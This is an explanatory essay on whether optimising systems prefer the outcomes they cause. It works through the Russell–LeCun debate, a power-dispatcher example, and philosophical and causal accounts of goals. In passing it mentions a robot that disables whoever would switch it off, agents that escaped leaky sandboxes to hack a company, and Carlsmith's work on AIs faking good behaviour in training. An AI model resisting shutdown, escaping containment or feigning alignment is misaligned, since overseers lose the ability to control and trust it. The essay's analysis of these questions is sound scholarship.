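# Do optimising systems prefer the outcomes they cause, or are those outcomes side effects?

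## The question and a worked example

Optimisation is the search for the option that scores best on some measure, such as the shortest route or the cheapest production plan. A program or company that optimises also changes things that the measure leaves out. In the standard example, a power company that minimises its fuel bill emits tonnes of carbon dioxide, although its calculation does not include the gas. People who describe such cases often say that the system prefers the dirty plan or does not care about the air. It is not obvious whether this is a figure of speech or a claim that evidence could support or refute.

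In 2019, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun argued over a version of this question. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, is co-author of the most widely used textbook on AI. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was then chief AI scientist at Facebook. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just argued in a Scientific American opinion piece, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but not the goal itself. LeCun posted the piece on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the long argument that followed in the comments.

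Russell opened with a thought experiment about a coffee-fetching robot that disables whoever might switch it off. The part relevant to emissions came later, when the AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines out of line with human values. Russell answered that people do so all the time, because the usual way of building AI treats the objective as fixed and known. He gave the examples of social media feeds that maximise clicks, photo-labelling software that minimises total errors, and fossil fuel companies that maximise profit, the last of which he credited to the inventor Danny Hillis. In a Financial Times column that the NZ Herald reprinted, he called the fossil fuel industry "a machine that has human components but functions as a machine".

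LeCun replied that these problems "have nothing to do with AI per se". He argued that getting corporations to work for the common good is a matter of law, economics and policy, and requires a quick way to change an objective once trouble appears, as Facebook had done. Russell then used the economic term externalities for "the things not stated in the given objective function that get damaged" when a system optimises that function. He also offered climate change as a counterexample to LeCun's claim that existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such. Nobody created the corporation in order to endanger humanity, but Russell said fossil fuel companies anticipated global warming five decades ago and campaigned successfully to go on burning carbon.

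The two men disagreed less than their tone suggests. LeCun granted that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must update objectives when bad effects emerge. He doubted only that anyone would inadvertently build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. But neither of them explained what would have to be true for a machine or a company to be seeking the damage rather than merely causing it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, wrote in his *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that "confusion hangs thick in the air". He thought the participants should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal. There is a similar confusion about emissions. Russell's climate story needs different terms for the warming, which nobody set out to produce, and for the continued freedom to burn carbon,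 which companies worked for because it protected their profits.

### Definitions

An *objective* is the function that designers build or train a system to minimise or maximise. Engineers speak of costs or losses when less is better and of rewards or utilities when more is better, but these differ only in sign, since minimising a cost C is the same as maximising −C. In a tweet quoted in *Yann LeCun: We only design machines that minimize costs*, LeCun suggested that the difference matters more than that. He argued that cost functions have a lower bound at zero, so minimising them cannot make a machine run out of control unless its designers are very foolish. The commentary on the tweet points out that many costs never reach zero, because desirable outcomes compete with one another or run into resource limits. A system that cannot reach zero still does better on its objective with each further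 reduction in cost.

An *optimising system* is one that selects its outputs for scoring well on an objective, or one that some process selected for scoring well. The definition includes both conditions because of language models. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes planning as starting from a desired state of the world and using optimisation to find a sequence of actions that leads there. He says a pure language model doesn't do this when it writes, because it produces one word after another without any search. Some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to pick the best, which he counts as a primitive form of search. Even a pure language model meets the second condition, though, because a training process adjusted its parameters against an objective.

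An *outcome preference* is a disposition to act so that one state of the world comes about rather than another, because of the difference between them. The last clause matters most, because every action changes many things, down to the positions of air molecules, and hardly any of those changes help explain why the action happened. The definition does not require feelings or consciousness.

Three further terms classify an action's outcomes by the part they play in explaining it. Russell told Piper (2019), in *AI could be a disaster for humanity*, that the passenger of a self-driving car gives it an objective, such as being at the airport. Arrival is then the *end*, an outcome that the system pursues for its own sake. Getting onto the motorway is a *means*, an outcome that the system pursues because it helps to bring about the end. The noise along the motorway is a *side effect*, because the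 journey causes it but it plays no part in why the car took that road, even if someone foresaw it.

In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on others and is missing from the decision-maker's accounts. The noise is both an externality and a side effect. Calling it a side effect is a claim about why the system acted as it did, while calling it an externality is a claim about who bears the noise and whether the decision-maker counted it.

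Russell's own examples show that a system may or may not have a reason to cause a harm that its objective omits. In the same interview he imagined asking a highly capable system to restore carbon dioxide to its historical level. The easiest way, he said, would be to get rid of the things that produce the gas, "which happen to be humans". The objective does not mention human deaths, so they meet his definition of an externality, but they are the means by which the system reaches its target, not a side effect. In the Facebook thread, he likewise put air pollution next to the manipulation of people's preferences. A factory gains nothing from the smoke itself, but a program scored on clicks may well gain when a user's tastes become easier to predict.

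### Where a preference might sit

If something in a given case does favour the emissions, it could be the objective as written, the resulting system, or the institution that chose the objective and deployed the system.

Russell's 2019 argument is mostly about the written objective. In a New York Times piece excerpted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), he wrote that machines, "unlike humans, have no objectives of their own", and so people give them some. He calls this arrangement the standard model of AI. On this picture, the system pursues only the objective it is given, so one can find out what it pursues by reading that objective. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) expected the standard model to become steadily less workable in real applications, because objectives are difficult to specify completely and correctly.

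LeCun challenged that picture in the thread. He wrote that nearly all AI systems learn in advance by optimising an objective and then carry out their task "with no regards to the objective", so they cannot spontaneously depart from what they learned. He added that nobody had a good design for a machine that comes up with new strategies for its objective in the real world. That claim is now dated, as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. But his underlying point still holds. The fact that an objective shaped a network during training does not mean that the network contains or uses that objective.

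Russell has since moved some way towards looking at the system as well. In Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he says that in about 2020 developers began training systems to imitate what people write and say. These people want to stay alive, be rich and gain power, and he thinks systems trained on their words will probably end up with the same objectives. If he is right, a system could have preferences that appear in no formula, and someone reading its training objective, which concerns only the prediction of text, would miss them.

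LeCun told Forlini that the agents in the recent incidents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed the people who had designed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain such agents. He may well be right about who is responsible. His answer is less helpful for working out what the agents were after, because an agent can do exactly what someone asked and still take harmful steps along the way that weren't part of the request. A company can also be responsible for a harm that its program has no preference about, as when the company knows about the harm and profits from it but the program has no information about it.

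### A dispatcher with two power plants

A small scheduling problem, with invented figures, gives these terms something to work on. A grid company has to supply 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity. It leaves the choice of plants to a computer program, the dispatcher, whose objective is to meet the demand at the lowest cost. A coal plant offers up to 80 MWh at $30 per MWh and emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each. A gas plant also offers up to 80 MWh, at $45 per MWh, and emits 0.4 tonnes for each. Write *c* for the output from coal and *g* for the output from gas, both in MWh. The problem is then:

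minimise 30*c* + 45*g*, subject to *c* + *g* = 100, with *c* and *g* each between 0 and 80.

Since *g* must equal 100 − *c*, the cost is 4,500 − 15*c* dollars. Each MWh that the dispatcher moves from gas to coal saves $15, so it uses all the available coal and meets the remaining demand with gas.

| | Coal | Gas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (MWh) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Cost | $2,400 | $900 | $3,300 |
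| Carbon dioxide (tonnes) | 72 | 8 | 80 |

Every plan that meets the demand costs at least $3,300, so this is a cost that never gets near zero. The objective does not include emissions. Does the dispatcher prefer the emissions it causes, or are they a side effect?

Someone who saw only the schedule might reasonably think the dispatcher prefers higher emissions. Total emissions are 40 + 0.5*c* tonnes, where *c* is the number of MWh supplied by coal. Coal has to supply at least 20 MWh because gas can supply at most 80, so the possible totals run from 50 to 80 tonnes, and the dispatcher picks the plan that emits 80. With these figures, every extra MWh of coal both lowers the cost and raises emissions, so a program designed to maximise emissions within the same limits would return an identical schedule. One cannot tell from the schedule alone which program produced it.

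The code can settle the question in this example. The dispatcher works with prices, capacities and demand, but not emission rates, so the 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide appear to be a side effect. The dispatcher is unusually transparent, though, because its program does nothing except find the minimum of a written formula. If the company had trained a neural network to produce schedules instead, there would be no such formula inside it to read, only a very large number of parameters and a record of behaviour. The code also doesn't show what the company wanted. Its engineers may never have thought about carbon dioxide, or they may have had the emission rates and left them out because nobody charged the company for the gas, or because coal was where it made its money. The program and its emissions would be the same in each case, even though what the engineers or the company wanted might differ.

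Several kinds of evidence bear on different parts of such questions. Philosophers have argued about what a preference is, which helps an investigator decide what to look for but does not show whether a particular machine has one. Causal models, which are diagrams of what influences what, can show whether causing a given outcome would benefit a system, provided that the diagram is right. Mathematical results show what optimisation does to quantities that an objective omits, under assumptions that real systems may not meet. Other arguments concern which behaviour a training process rewards, though the trained network may do something else. In controlled experiments, researchers can change one factor and see whether the behaviour changes, usually in situations they have invented. Field studies and incident reports deal with systems in actual use, where it is much harder to isolate a cause. Research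 on firms and regulators examines what the people behind the objective knew and what they stood to gain from leaving something out.

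## What philosophers take a preference to be

The dispatcher's code seemed to show whether it preferred the outcomes it caused, which couldn't be determined from its schedule alone. This assumes that a program's preferences depend on what it computes, and many philosophers and economists would disagree. Some think a preference is only a pattern in choices. Others consider whether describing a system as having goals helps to predict its behaviour, what the system stores internally, or what process produced it and why.

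A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below 20°C and off when it is warmer. A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move with the best score. People are rarely serious when they say a thermostat wants the room to be warm, but chess players talk naturally about what an engine is trying to do. An account of preference should either explain that difference or give a reason to ignore it.

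### Revealed preference

Economists usually infer preferences from choices. If a shopper takes tea whenever she could have had coffee for the same price, she prefers tea, and nobody needs to know what went on in her head. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave this approach its standard mathematical form. They considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities, and they listed conditions, or axioms, that its choices should meet. Textbooks now usually give four:

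- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a half chance of A to a half chance of B when the other half of the gamble is the same.

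Any agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it had assigned a number, called a utility, to every outcome and always picked the lottery with the highest expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The agent's choices determine its utilities except for the zero point and the unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in temperature scales such as Celsius and Fahrenheit.

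The usual argument for meeting the conditions is the money pump. An agent that prefers coal plants to gas, gas to oil and oil to coal, and that will pay a dollar for each swap, ends up after three swaps with the plant it started with and three dollars fewer. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a post that explains the theorem, concludes from the axioms that anyone trying to steer the future in a consistent direction must be an expected utility maximiser.

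The dispatcher meets the conditions. It chooses the cheaper of any two plans, and if prices are uncertain it can minimise the expected cost, so a utility function equal to minus the cost represents its choices. The thermostat's choices fit a utility function that peaks at 20°C, and the engine's fit one that is highest for a win, lower for a draw and lowest for a loss.

The theorem also helps a little in judging whether the dispatcher has a preference about emissions, because it concerns choices between all pairs of options, not just those that come up on a particular day. Suppose two plans cost the same, but one emits 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the other 80. The dispatcher would have no reason to choose one over the other. If it always returned whichever plan came first in its list, its choice would reflect the order of the list rather than a preference about emissions.

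This all depends on what may count as a utility function, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed in 2018 how little the bare idea rules out. Take any policy, meaning any rule that fixes which action *a* a system takes after each possible history *h*. Then define a utility function as follows:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

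A system that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and no other behaviour can do better, so the system maximises *U* perfectly. A function like this can be constructed for any system. A thermostat whose broken sensor leaves the heating on all summer perfectly maximises a function that scores 1 for leaving the heating on. The dispatcher maximises a function that scores 1 for running 80 MWh of coal and 20 of gas, whatever they cost.

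The axioms do not block this, because most of them concern lotteries. In a deterministic world, where each action has one known result, an observer never sees the system choose between gambles. Only transitivity is left to check, and the observer can always satisfy it by ranking the history the system chose above the ones it did not. Every possible behaviour then maximises some utility function, so the fact that the dispatcher's behaviour does so is no evidence about whether it prefers low cost.

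Shah objected to the idea that a machine must pursue goals simply because it is intelligent, but he left open whether people would build goal-directed machines for other reasons. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagreed with him and argued that coherence arguments do push systems towards being goal-directed. She calls a system goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She is partly right, because a training process that scores a system on the money it has left at the end will weed out one that pays for trades that return it to where it started. But the score supplies the favoured outcome in this example, and coherence adds only that the system should not pursue it wastefully.

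The natural reply to the triviality objection is to restrict which utility functions count. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, note that any measure of goals must stop a utility function from overfitting the behaviour it is supposed to explain. One way is to allow only functions over states of the world, leaving out the system's own actions. Another is to penalise complicated functions. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* develops the second idea by counting a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected utility maximiser.

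That post's example is a robot that just twitches. A program could predict it by modelling the whole world and picking the twitch with the best consequences, according to a function that happens to favour exactly those consequences. A program that prints "twitch" repeatedly is much shorter and just as accurate, so the robot isn't goal-directed. A program's length depends on its programming language, but changing the language shifts the comparison by at most a constant.

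The thermostat probably fails this test too, since "on below 20, off above" is shorter than any model of the room combined with a wish for warmth. The dispatcher's mechanical and goal descriptions are more or less the same, because its mechanism looks for the cheapest plan.

Restricting the functions rules out Shah's construction but creates two problems. A chess player who wants to win without cheating cares how the final position came about, and a function over final positions cannot express that. Simple functions over world states also fit some things that nobody would say have preferences. A ball in a bowl comes to rest at the lowest point, so "minimise height" is a very simple description of its behaviour.

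While prices stay fixed, the dispatcher's emissions in tonnes equal 190 minus one-thirtieth of its cost in dollars, so "minimise cost" and "maximise emissions" rank all plans in the same order. Both goals are short and concern the state of the world, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either description. In an earlier post, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah admitted that he had no theory of which goals should count. He wanted to include human well-being and exclude picking actions that begin with the letter A, but could not say in general what separates them.

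### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal to the extent that ascribing the goal to it helps predict its behaviour, and that no further fact about its internal workings needs to be true. One can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and will act sensibly given them. Dennett called this last approach the intentional stance.

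*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that one could in principle work out a chess engine's next move by executing its source code on paper, but that in most contexts it is better to ask what one would do to win in its position.

Attributing a goal to a system helps us predict what it will do when circumstances change. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay that questions some arguments for AI catastrophe, imagines a rat that has learned to walk three steps and press a lever for food when a note sounds. An experimenter then puts the rat six steps from the lever. Anyone who expects it to walk six steps and press the lever, rather than walk three and paw the air, is treating it as an agent. Shah makes the same point in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* with two programs that play noughts and crosses. One searches for the best move under the rules,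 while the other looks up each move in a giant table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the one using the table loses to almost anybody.

The thermostat does modestly on this test. It keeps the heating on for longer if someone opens a window, as one would expect of something that wanted the room at 20°C, but it lets the room go cold if someone puts a lamp next to its sensor. The engine copes with a vast range of new positions, but only in chess. The dispatcher copes with new plants and new prices, and the prediction that it will choose the cheapest plan is right each time. So the dispatcher has the goal of low cost, at least in the situations its inputs describe.

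A standing worry is that the usefulness of treating a system as having goals depends on who is predicting it. In the comments on *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Shah replied that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by treating them as pursuing goals, but that this is no reason to fear the laptops. He had already suggested in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* that calling something goal-directed may sometimes express only the speaker's ignorance of how it works. For example, people stop seeing purposes in wind and rain once they understand the weather.

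### Putting a number on it

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a formal measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG is how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a particular utility function than by guessing at random.

The calculation starts with a causal model of the system and its surroundings, in which the investigator picks out a decision and a utility function *U*. A system might pursue *U* well or badly, so the method considers every average score on *U* that some policy could achieve. For each one it finds the policy that achieves that score and is otherwise as random as possible. Randomness here is entropy, and maximising it avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. For a single decision, these policies choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × the option's expected utility).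 At *β* = 0 the choice is random, a large positive *β* gives near-perfect pursuit of *U*, and a negative *β* gives a system that does badly on purpose. The method then keeps whichever of these models best predicts what the system actually does:

MEG(π, *U*) = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( ln *m*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, *m* is one of the maximum-entropy models, *d* is the decision, *s* is the information available when the system makes it, and *n* is the number of options. The sum runs over decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The first logarithm measures how well the model predicts the decision, and the second measures how well a random guess would.

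Suppose that the dispatcher has only two plans to choose from each day. One is the coal-heavy plan from the first section. The other, with 20 MWh of coal and 80 of gas, costs $900 more and emits 30 tonnes less. If the program takes the cheaper plan with probability *p*, the best available model also gives that plan probability *p*, and the score for one decision is

*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2.

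A program that always takes the cheaper plan scores ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the maximum for two options. One that takes it 75% of the time scores −0.56 + 0.69, or about 0.13, and one that chooses at random scores 0. The paper's worked example is a mouse that heads towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time, which scores 0.19. The score for 75% is low because a single decision of that quality is weak evidence of a purpose. Scores add up, so a hundred such decisions would score about 13.

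The maximum score also rises with the number of options. The thermostat can only switch on or off, so it can never score more than ln 2, or about 0.69, per decision. An engine with thirty legal moves and one best move can score ln 30, or about 3.4, per decision. The measure therefore partly explains why people take the engine's goals more seriously.

The score also depends on how easy the goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a target square while wind blew it towards a cliff. The score fell when they made the agent act at random more often, as it should. It also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to four, even though the agent still acted optimally, because reaching a target that many policies would reach is weak evidence that the agent was aiming for it. For the same reason, the dispatcher scores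 0 for meeting the demand for electricity, since every plan open to it does so, even though supplying electricity is the reason anyone runs the program. The score would have been high if the options had included plans that caused a blackout.

The emissions example shows a more serious limit of the measure. Multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues wanted this property because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. But the dispatcher's emissions are a rescaled version of its cost, so a program that always takes the cheaper plan scores 0.69 for both. It also gets the same score for low emissions as for high ones, because the measure has no sign. The paper suggests making the score negative for a system that does worse than chance. That would rule out low emissions as the dispatcher's goal,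 but "low cost" and "high emissions" would still tie.

The scores for low cost and emissions differ once fuel prices vary. Suppose coal is cheaper on 75% of days, gas is cheaper on the rest, and the dispatcher always takes the cheaper plan. Its score for low cost is still 0.69. A model based on emissions cannot predict which days the dispatcher will switch to gas, so at best it gives coal a 75% chance every day, and the score for emissions drops to 0.13. If each fuel were cheaper half the time, the emissions score would be 0.

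The program has no information about carbon dioxide. It scores 0.13 rather than zero only because cheap plans tend to be dirty. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious goal may predict behaviour in one set of situations because it correlates with a true one, and they leave it to future work to separate the two by intervening on the system's surroundings.

They also prove that if a decision affects a target only through certain other variables, the score for those variables is at least as high as the score for the target. With fixed prices, the dispatcher affects cost only through the amounts of coal and gas, so its score for those amounts is at least as high as its score for cost. A high score therefore cannot show whether something is an end or a means. The next section uses causal models to make that distinction.

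### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections vary the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. In one, the maze contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. In another, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They worry that random behaviour counts as optimal pursuit of the goal in such cases.

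The formula handles these cases better than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. When every action earns the same utility, the maximum-entropy model is a random guess, so its advantage over a random guess is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard grant in a footnote that the mouse without cheese scores 0, but they object that 0 is then also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is correct but barely weakens the formula, because a score of 0 means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal. They are also right that a mouse might crave cheese in a maze that has none, and MacDermott and colleagues themselves write that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a later method, from Everitt and colleagues, that first estimates what a system is able to do and then measures how far it uses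 that ability for a given task.

Their point about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The dispatcher might want cheap electricity, or whatever its price file lists as cheap. An investigator can separate those last two descriptions by entering a wrong price, which will lead the program to choose a plan that is cheap on file but expensive in reality. Further tests would rule out other descriptions, but there will always be some that no test has yet separated. The same is true of every hypothesis that goes beyond its data, and scientists don't usually conclude from this that what they are studying exists only in the observer's interpretation.

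They also point out that the method cannot handle loops in the diagram of influences, such as the one that arises when two mice compete for the cheese and each one's best move depends on the other's. Tools from game theory can break such loops, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Electricity markets contain similar loops, since plant owners may change their bids after watching how the dispatcher responds, so it may be impossible to get a clean score for a program in a live market.

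Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measurement describes the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. Velocity is also relative to a frame of reference, yet people who agree on the frame get the same figure. Likewise, investigators who agree on the options, the variables and the range of situations will get the same scores for the dispatcher. The choice of frame still greatly affects those scores, as the score of 0 for meeting demand showed, so investigators should state which frame they used. Rajcic and Søgaard would probably not object to that, since they are open to using such measures as practical tools if the assumptions are explicit.

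### Stored goals

Many people object that the intentional stance leaves out a system's internal workings. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* distinguishes between a system that someone could describe after the fact as maximising a function and a system whose workings actually maximise it. According to the essay, a system plans for an outcome when it represents that outcome internally and selects actions mainly by how likely they are to bring it about. On this kind of account, a preference requires a stored goal that steers what the system does.

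The chess engine meets that standard because it can recognise checkmate and chooses moves by the positions they lead to. A program that looked up the same moves in a table would not meet it. The thermostat falls in between. Its dial setting is a stored target, and it controls the heating by comparing that target with the measured temperature, but it has no model of what the heating will do. Whether it has a minimal preference or none depends on how much planning one thinks a preference requires.

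The dispatcher chooses plans for their low cost, and emissions do not affect the choice. If the engineers added a line of code that printed each schedule's carbon dioxide emissions, the program would hold that figure, but the figure would still not affect which plan it picked.

One can test for steering by changing what the system stores. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes such tests to separate systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise them. Replacing the dispatcher's two prices, 30 and 45, with the two emission rates, 0.9 and 0.4, makes the same program return 20 MWh of coal and 80 of gas, which cuts emissions from 80 tonnes to 50.

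In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this arrangement clean goal-directedness. The system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. He contrasts this with messy goal-directedness, in which apparent goals emerge from a tangle of local habits, impulses and rules of thumb. He offers humans as an example of a mixture, since they can reason through unfamiliar tasks but also take a cookie as they pass the jar without having decided to. Messiness can be an advantage. A bond trader with well-trained instincts will often beat one who reasons out every trade, though the same instincts would fail in another market. Carlsmith admits that he isn't fully clear about the distinction, and he treats it as a matter of degree.

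If the grid company replaced the dispatcher with a trained neural network, the network might have learned a few hundred habits, such as running more coal on winter mornings, that together kept costs low in training even though none of them was about cost. Someone taking the intentional stance would say the network prefers low cost for as long as conditions resemble the training data. Someone who thinks a preference requires a stored goal would have to look inside the network, and might not find one.

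Rajcic and Søgaard think such a search may be hopeless. Different systems, or different parts of one system, can realise the same goal in very different ways. What makes something a goal can also lie partly outside the system. A mouse may search for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow. Similarly, the number 30 in the dispatcher's memory stands for dollars per MWh only because someone connected the program to a price feed.

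They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights alone which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence about goals. The networks sorted points into two groups and had no effect on any environment, so they probably had no goals to find. Also, networks that compute much the same thing can have very different weights, so raw weights are an unpromising place to look for goals.

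Rajcic and Søgaard cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that brain activity in mice tracked progress through the structure of a task. They interpret this to mean that the mice did not need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it. If they are right, requiring a stored representation of the end state for a preference is too strict, and it would be more reasonable to require only that something inside the system keeps its behaviour on course.

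### Functions and history

The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Both are regular effects, and doctors find the sound useful, but only pumping is what the heart is for. The philosopher Larry Wright explained the difference in his 1973 paper *Functions*. On his analysis, a thing's function is an effect it has that explains why the thing is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they make a sound.

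Wright meant his analysis to cover artefacts as well as organs, and it fits the three machines. Householders install thermostats because they keep rooms at a steady temperature, programmers keep the versions of an engine that win more games, and the grid company runs the dispatcher because it lowers the bill. The carbon dioxide the dispatcher causes is, like the sound of the heart, a reliable effect that doesn't help explain why the program exists.

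An account based on history can give different answers for identical programs. If the company's owner had chosen this dispatcher to keep the coal plant busy, burning coal would be part of the program's function, even though its code would be the same. A copy that arose by accident would have no function, although it would produce the same schedules. Some philosophers regard that as a decisive objection.

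Something can have a function without having a preference. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives the example of a cactus, which grows spines because spines deterred the animals that ate its ancestors. It keeps growing them in a greenhouse with no animals to deter. Evolution gave the spines a function, but the plant does not adjust what it does according to whether they are serving that function.

Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who works on artificial agency, applies accounts of this kind to machine learning in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). In supervised learning, training adjusts a system until its output for each of many inputs is close to the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the system's actions affect what it encounters next, and training strengthens whatever leads to more reward over the whole sequence. Butlin argues that systems of both kinds learn to respond selectively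 to their inputs, but that only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's later benefits and produces systems that exploit the effects of their own outputs. He concludes that these systems are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning are not.

The company could train a replacement dispatcher by imitation or by reinforcement. A network trained to copy ten years of schedules would learn which schedules go with which prices, but its training would not depend on what its own schedules caused. A network trained by reinforcement, on a grid with a large battery, might learn that charging the battery tonight lowers tomorrow's costs. It would then charge the battery because of that later effect, which looks much more like wanting something. On Butlin's reasoning, the training method matters only because of this link between actions and their later effects. A system trained by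 reinforcement on single, unconnected decisions would have no later effects to exploit.

A dispatcher of this kind could also come to use emissions as a means to low cost. If a regulator handed out next year's free pollution permits in proportion to this year's emissions, a network trained on costs over several years could learn to burn extra coal to collect more permits. The extra emissions would stop being useful as soon as the regulator changed the rule.

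### Low cost and emissions

The original dispatcher is much simpler than that, and each account gives some support for saying that it prefers low cost. A utility function equal to minus the cost represents its choices, we can predict them under any prices by assuming that it wants the cheapest plan, and its code compares plans by cost. The historical account gives the weakest support. The program's function is to lower the bill, but its engineers wrote it by hand and it has learned nothing from the effects of its schedules, so Butlin's argument gives no reason to call it an agent. Someone who holds the historical account could reasonably attribute the preference to the company and regard the program as the company's tool.

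None of the accounts treats emissions as an end. Unrestricted revealed preference comes closest, but only because it counts anything a system does as something the system prefers. A simple function that rewards emissions fits the schedules until gas becomes cheaper than coal, and then it predicts the wrong schedule. The code contains no emission rates, and the company did not install the program to produce carbon dioxide.

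## How causal models tell ends, means and side effects apart

The philosopher Michael Bratman imagined two wartime pilots. Terror Bomber plans to kill the children in an enemy school because he expects the terrified population to force a surrender. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory because the enemy can't fight on without it. The factory is next to the school, so he knows his bombs will also kill the children, and after worrying about this he decides victory justifies their deaths. Both pilots expect the same deaths, but only Terror Bomber seems to intend them.

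In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman explained the difference by the role an intention plays in planning. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for example by finding out when the school is full, while Strategic Bomber does not. Terror Bomber also has to reject plans that would interfere with killing them. If his commander proposed a troop movement that would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school, he would have a reason to object, whereas Strategic Bomber could welcome it. If the children moved to another building, Terror Bomber would target that building instead, while Strategic Bomber would still bomb the factory.

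Following a moving target is the easiest of these tests to apply to a machine. The dispatcher adjusts its schedule when fuel prices change. But if the coal plant began to capture half of its carbon dioxide at no charge, the dispatcher would not schedule more coal power to bring emissions back up. By this test, it aims at low cost and not at emissions.

Bratman argued in *Two Faces of Intention* that people do not always intend what they do intentionally. For example, they can sometimes bring about a side effect intentionally without intending it. Causal models deal with what an agent intends, while surveys of ordinary speakers have mostly been about what an agent does intentionally.

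Philosophers often use the two pilots to defend the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a means can be wrong even when causing it as a side effect would be permissible. In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci objects that the standard story leaves too much unspecified about the pilots' circumstances and psychology, so other differences between them might explain the moral contrast. His objection is about morality, but it also applies to any comparison of what two agents intend. An investigator has to specify what causes what, what each agent believes and what each stands to gain.

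### Causal influence diagrams

In a causal influence diagram, arrows run from causes to their direct effects. A square stands for a decision, such as which plan to run. A circle, or chance node, stands for any other relevant fact about the world, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. A diamond, or utility node, stands for the quantity that the system tries to maximise. An arrow into a decision shows what information is available at the time. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point.

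For the dispatcher, the main arrows are:

- plan → fuel burned → cost
- plan → fuel burned → emissions

The utility is minus the cost. Fuel prices have an arrow into the plan, because the program reads them, and another into the cost, which depends on them. Emissions have no outgoing arrows.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. A system has one on a variable *X* if it could gain or lose on its objective by influencing *X* through its decision. Formally, the following has to hold for every optimal policy:

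E[*U* when *X* takes the value it would have under decision *d*] ≠ E[*U*]

*U* is the total utility and *d* is some decision the system could make. Everything except *X* and its effects stays as it would be under the system's actual policy.

As before, the dispatcher's coal-first plan costs $3,300 and emits 80 tonnes, while its gas-first plan costs $4,200 and emits 50. If the dispatcher chose coal-first but the plants burned the gas-first amounts of fuel, the cost would rise to $4,200, so it has an incentive to control the fuel burned. If it chose coal-first and only the emissions changed, to 50 tonnes, the cost would still be $3,300, so it has no incentive to control emissions.

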